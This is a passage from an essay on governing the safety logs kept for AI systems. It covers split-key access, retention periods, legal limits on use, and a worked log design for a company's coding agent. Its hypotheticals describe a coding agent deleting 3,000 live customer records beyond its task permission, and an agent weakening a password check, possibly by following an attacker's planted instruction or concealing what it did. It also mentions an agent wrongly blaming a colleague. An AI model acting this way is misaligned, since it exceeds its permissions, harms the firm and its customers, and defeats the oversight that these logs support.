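An action number links the views, so an explanation given to one person stays tied to the underlying event. The accounts clerk's colleague could learn that the agent had blamed them for a duplicate payment, and dispute it, without reading the clerk's conversation. Limited views keep a full transcript from circulating when someone needs only one fact from it, but they don't restrain whoever controls the full record.

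### Rules and institutions

Christakis published a second study in June 2026 with nineteen recommendations for providers, courts, regulators and legislators in Europe and the United States. He thinks existing law needs targeted improvement rather than replacement, and that users need both good policies and technical limits. A policy is needed to define which uses are acceptable, but without technical limits, compliance depends on the goodwill of whoever holds the data.

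A law that limits how records can be used can bind the police and the courts, which a company's promise can't. Singapore's contact-tracing statute and the American rule that protects pilots' reports to NASA are examples. A similar law for AI could bar the use of safety logs in unrelated lawsuits and staff appraisals. It would need exceptions, because a bereaved family or a wrongly accused defendant may need a log as evidence. A later parliament could widen those exceptions.

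Notice gives users a real choice only if it comes before the new use begins and that use is limited to records made after the notice. Christakis also proposes that providers tell users when a person reviews their conversation, or at least show them what kinds of access have occurred. Telling a suspected fraudster immediately would ruin an investigation, so some notices would have to wait.

An independent body, whose members don't answer to the team making the request, could approve or refuse new uses of safety logs. For referrals, a law could at least require companies to have a policy and follow it. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* summarises a proposal from the NYU Center on Tech Policy that would require chatbot providers to maintain, disclose and follow a policy on escalating violent threats.

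Companies should also publish how often they use safety logs for each secondary purpose, how many requests they refused, and how many people were affected. If a company reported using the logs for no staff investigations one year and 50 the next, outsiders could ask why. A company could hide some of the change by calling a new use "security", so an auditor would need to check the categories.

A sale is harder to guard against. A company can require any buyer to accept the same limits or delete the logs, but the buyer may change its terms later, and a bankruptcy court may put paying creditors first. Split keys could help if the outside key holder had agreed in advance to release its part only for the original purposes. The surest protection is to have few logs left at the time of a sale.

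### A log for a coding agent

Suppose a software firm with 200 developers uses a coding agent that edits files, runs commands and proposes changes. Dubois and colleagues advise researchers to define their purpose before they analyse a log, and a firm should do so before it starts keeping one. This firm wants to find out whether the agent exceeded its permissions or caused damage, and to repair the damage. It keeps three kinds of data:

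| Data | Kept for | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Action record: number, time, tool used, files or systems changed, the task that authorised the change, test results, and codes for the developer and the approver | 6 months | The security team and an auditor. Other staff see only entries that affect their work |
| Transcript: prompts, reasoning and tool results, after software has removed the passwords and personal details it recognises | 30 days, or 6 months for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data | Automated scanners at the time. Afterwards, nobody without both parts of the key |
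| List matching the codes to names | 6 months | The firm's data protection officer |

Six months is also the minimum the AI Act will set for high-risk systems, though a coding agent would not normally be one. The security team holds one part of the key to each transcript, and the staff's elected representatives hold the other. To open a transcript, the security team must give an incident number, identify the session and explain what it needs to find out. A hash chain records the release, and the developer normally hears about it within two weeks. Following a suggestion by Shi and DiFranzo, the firm suspends deletion when a dispute begins, but only for the actions in question.

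The firm also has to check how long the agent's provider keeps its own copy of the transcripts. If that is longer than 30 days, the firm's limit achieves little unless the provider agrees to a shorter period.

**An incident investigation.** The agent deletes 3,000 customer records from a live database, and a customer complains nine days later. Investigators search the action records for that database, find the deletion, and see that the task allowed changes only to test systems. The staff representatives agree to open one transcript, which shows that the agent took the database's address from an outdated settings file. The firm restores the records and corrects the file without anyone reading another session.

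The design works less well when damage stays hidden. Suppose the agent weakened a password check during a routine edit, and somebody noticed four months later. The action record would show who had approved the edit, but the transcript would be gone. Investigators might never learn whether the agent had made a mistake, followed an instruction planted by an attacker or concealed what it was doing. A firm that fears this more than misuse of the transcripts should keep them longer.

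Suppose the customer sues and its lawyers subpoena every agent log from the past year. The firm can't refuse a valid subpoena, and splitting the key doesn't help, because a court can order both key holders to cooperate. But the firm deleted most of the transcripts on schedule, before it had reason to expect a lawsuit. Once it expects one, it has to preserve everything relevant. Action numbers let the firm identify the sessions that involved the customer's database, so it can argue against handing over the rest. OpenAI said it could not make such a selection in the New York Times case. The firm can also ask the judge to bar the customer's lawyers from using the logs for anything else.

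The lawyers might subpoena the provider instead, but American courts generally don't let private litigants get the contents of messages that way from a company covered by the Stored Communications Act. Stanford CIS supports applying the Act to chatbots, noting that courts have treated what people send to websites as electronic communications for over 20 years. Applying it would protect the provider's copy but not the firm's own.

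A manager wants to read the transcripts of a developer whose code often fails its tests, for use in an appraisal. The request has no incident number, so the software rejects it, and the firm counts it as a refusal in its annual report. If the manager resubmits it as a security concern, the staff representatives can ask which incident it relates to.

The manager might ask for team totals instead, but these can also reveal individual results. If a team of 11 had 41 failed tests and ten of its members had 36 between them, the other person had five. The firm should therefore refuse to give totals for groups whose membership differs by only one or two people.

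The code repository is a much larger gap because it already records who submitted each change and when, and the manager can read it without using the safety log. The design protects what developers asked the agent and how they corrected it, but does little to hide the quality of their work.

It also does not protect a developer who told the agent to get around a security check. If a transcript opened for a genuine incident reveals this, disciplining the developer is close to the log's original purpose, and the developer should see the same transcript to be able to respond. The firm's directors could still decide to allow the logs to be used in appraisals, so a written agreement with the staff should require notice of any new purpose and exclude all earlier transcripts from that use.
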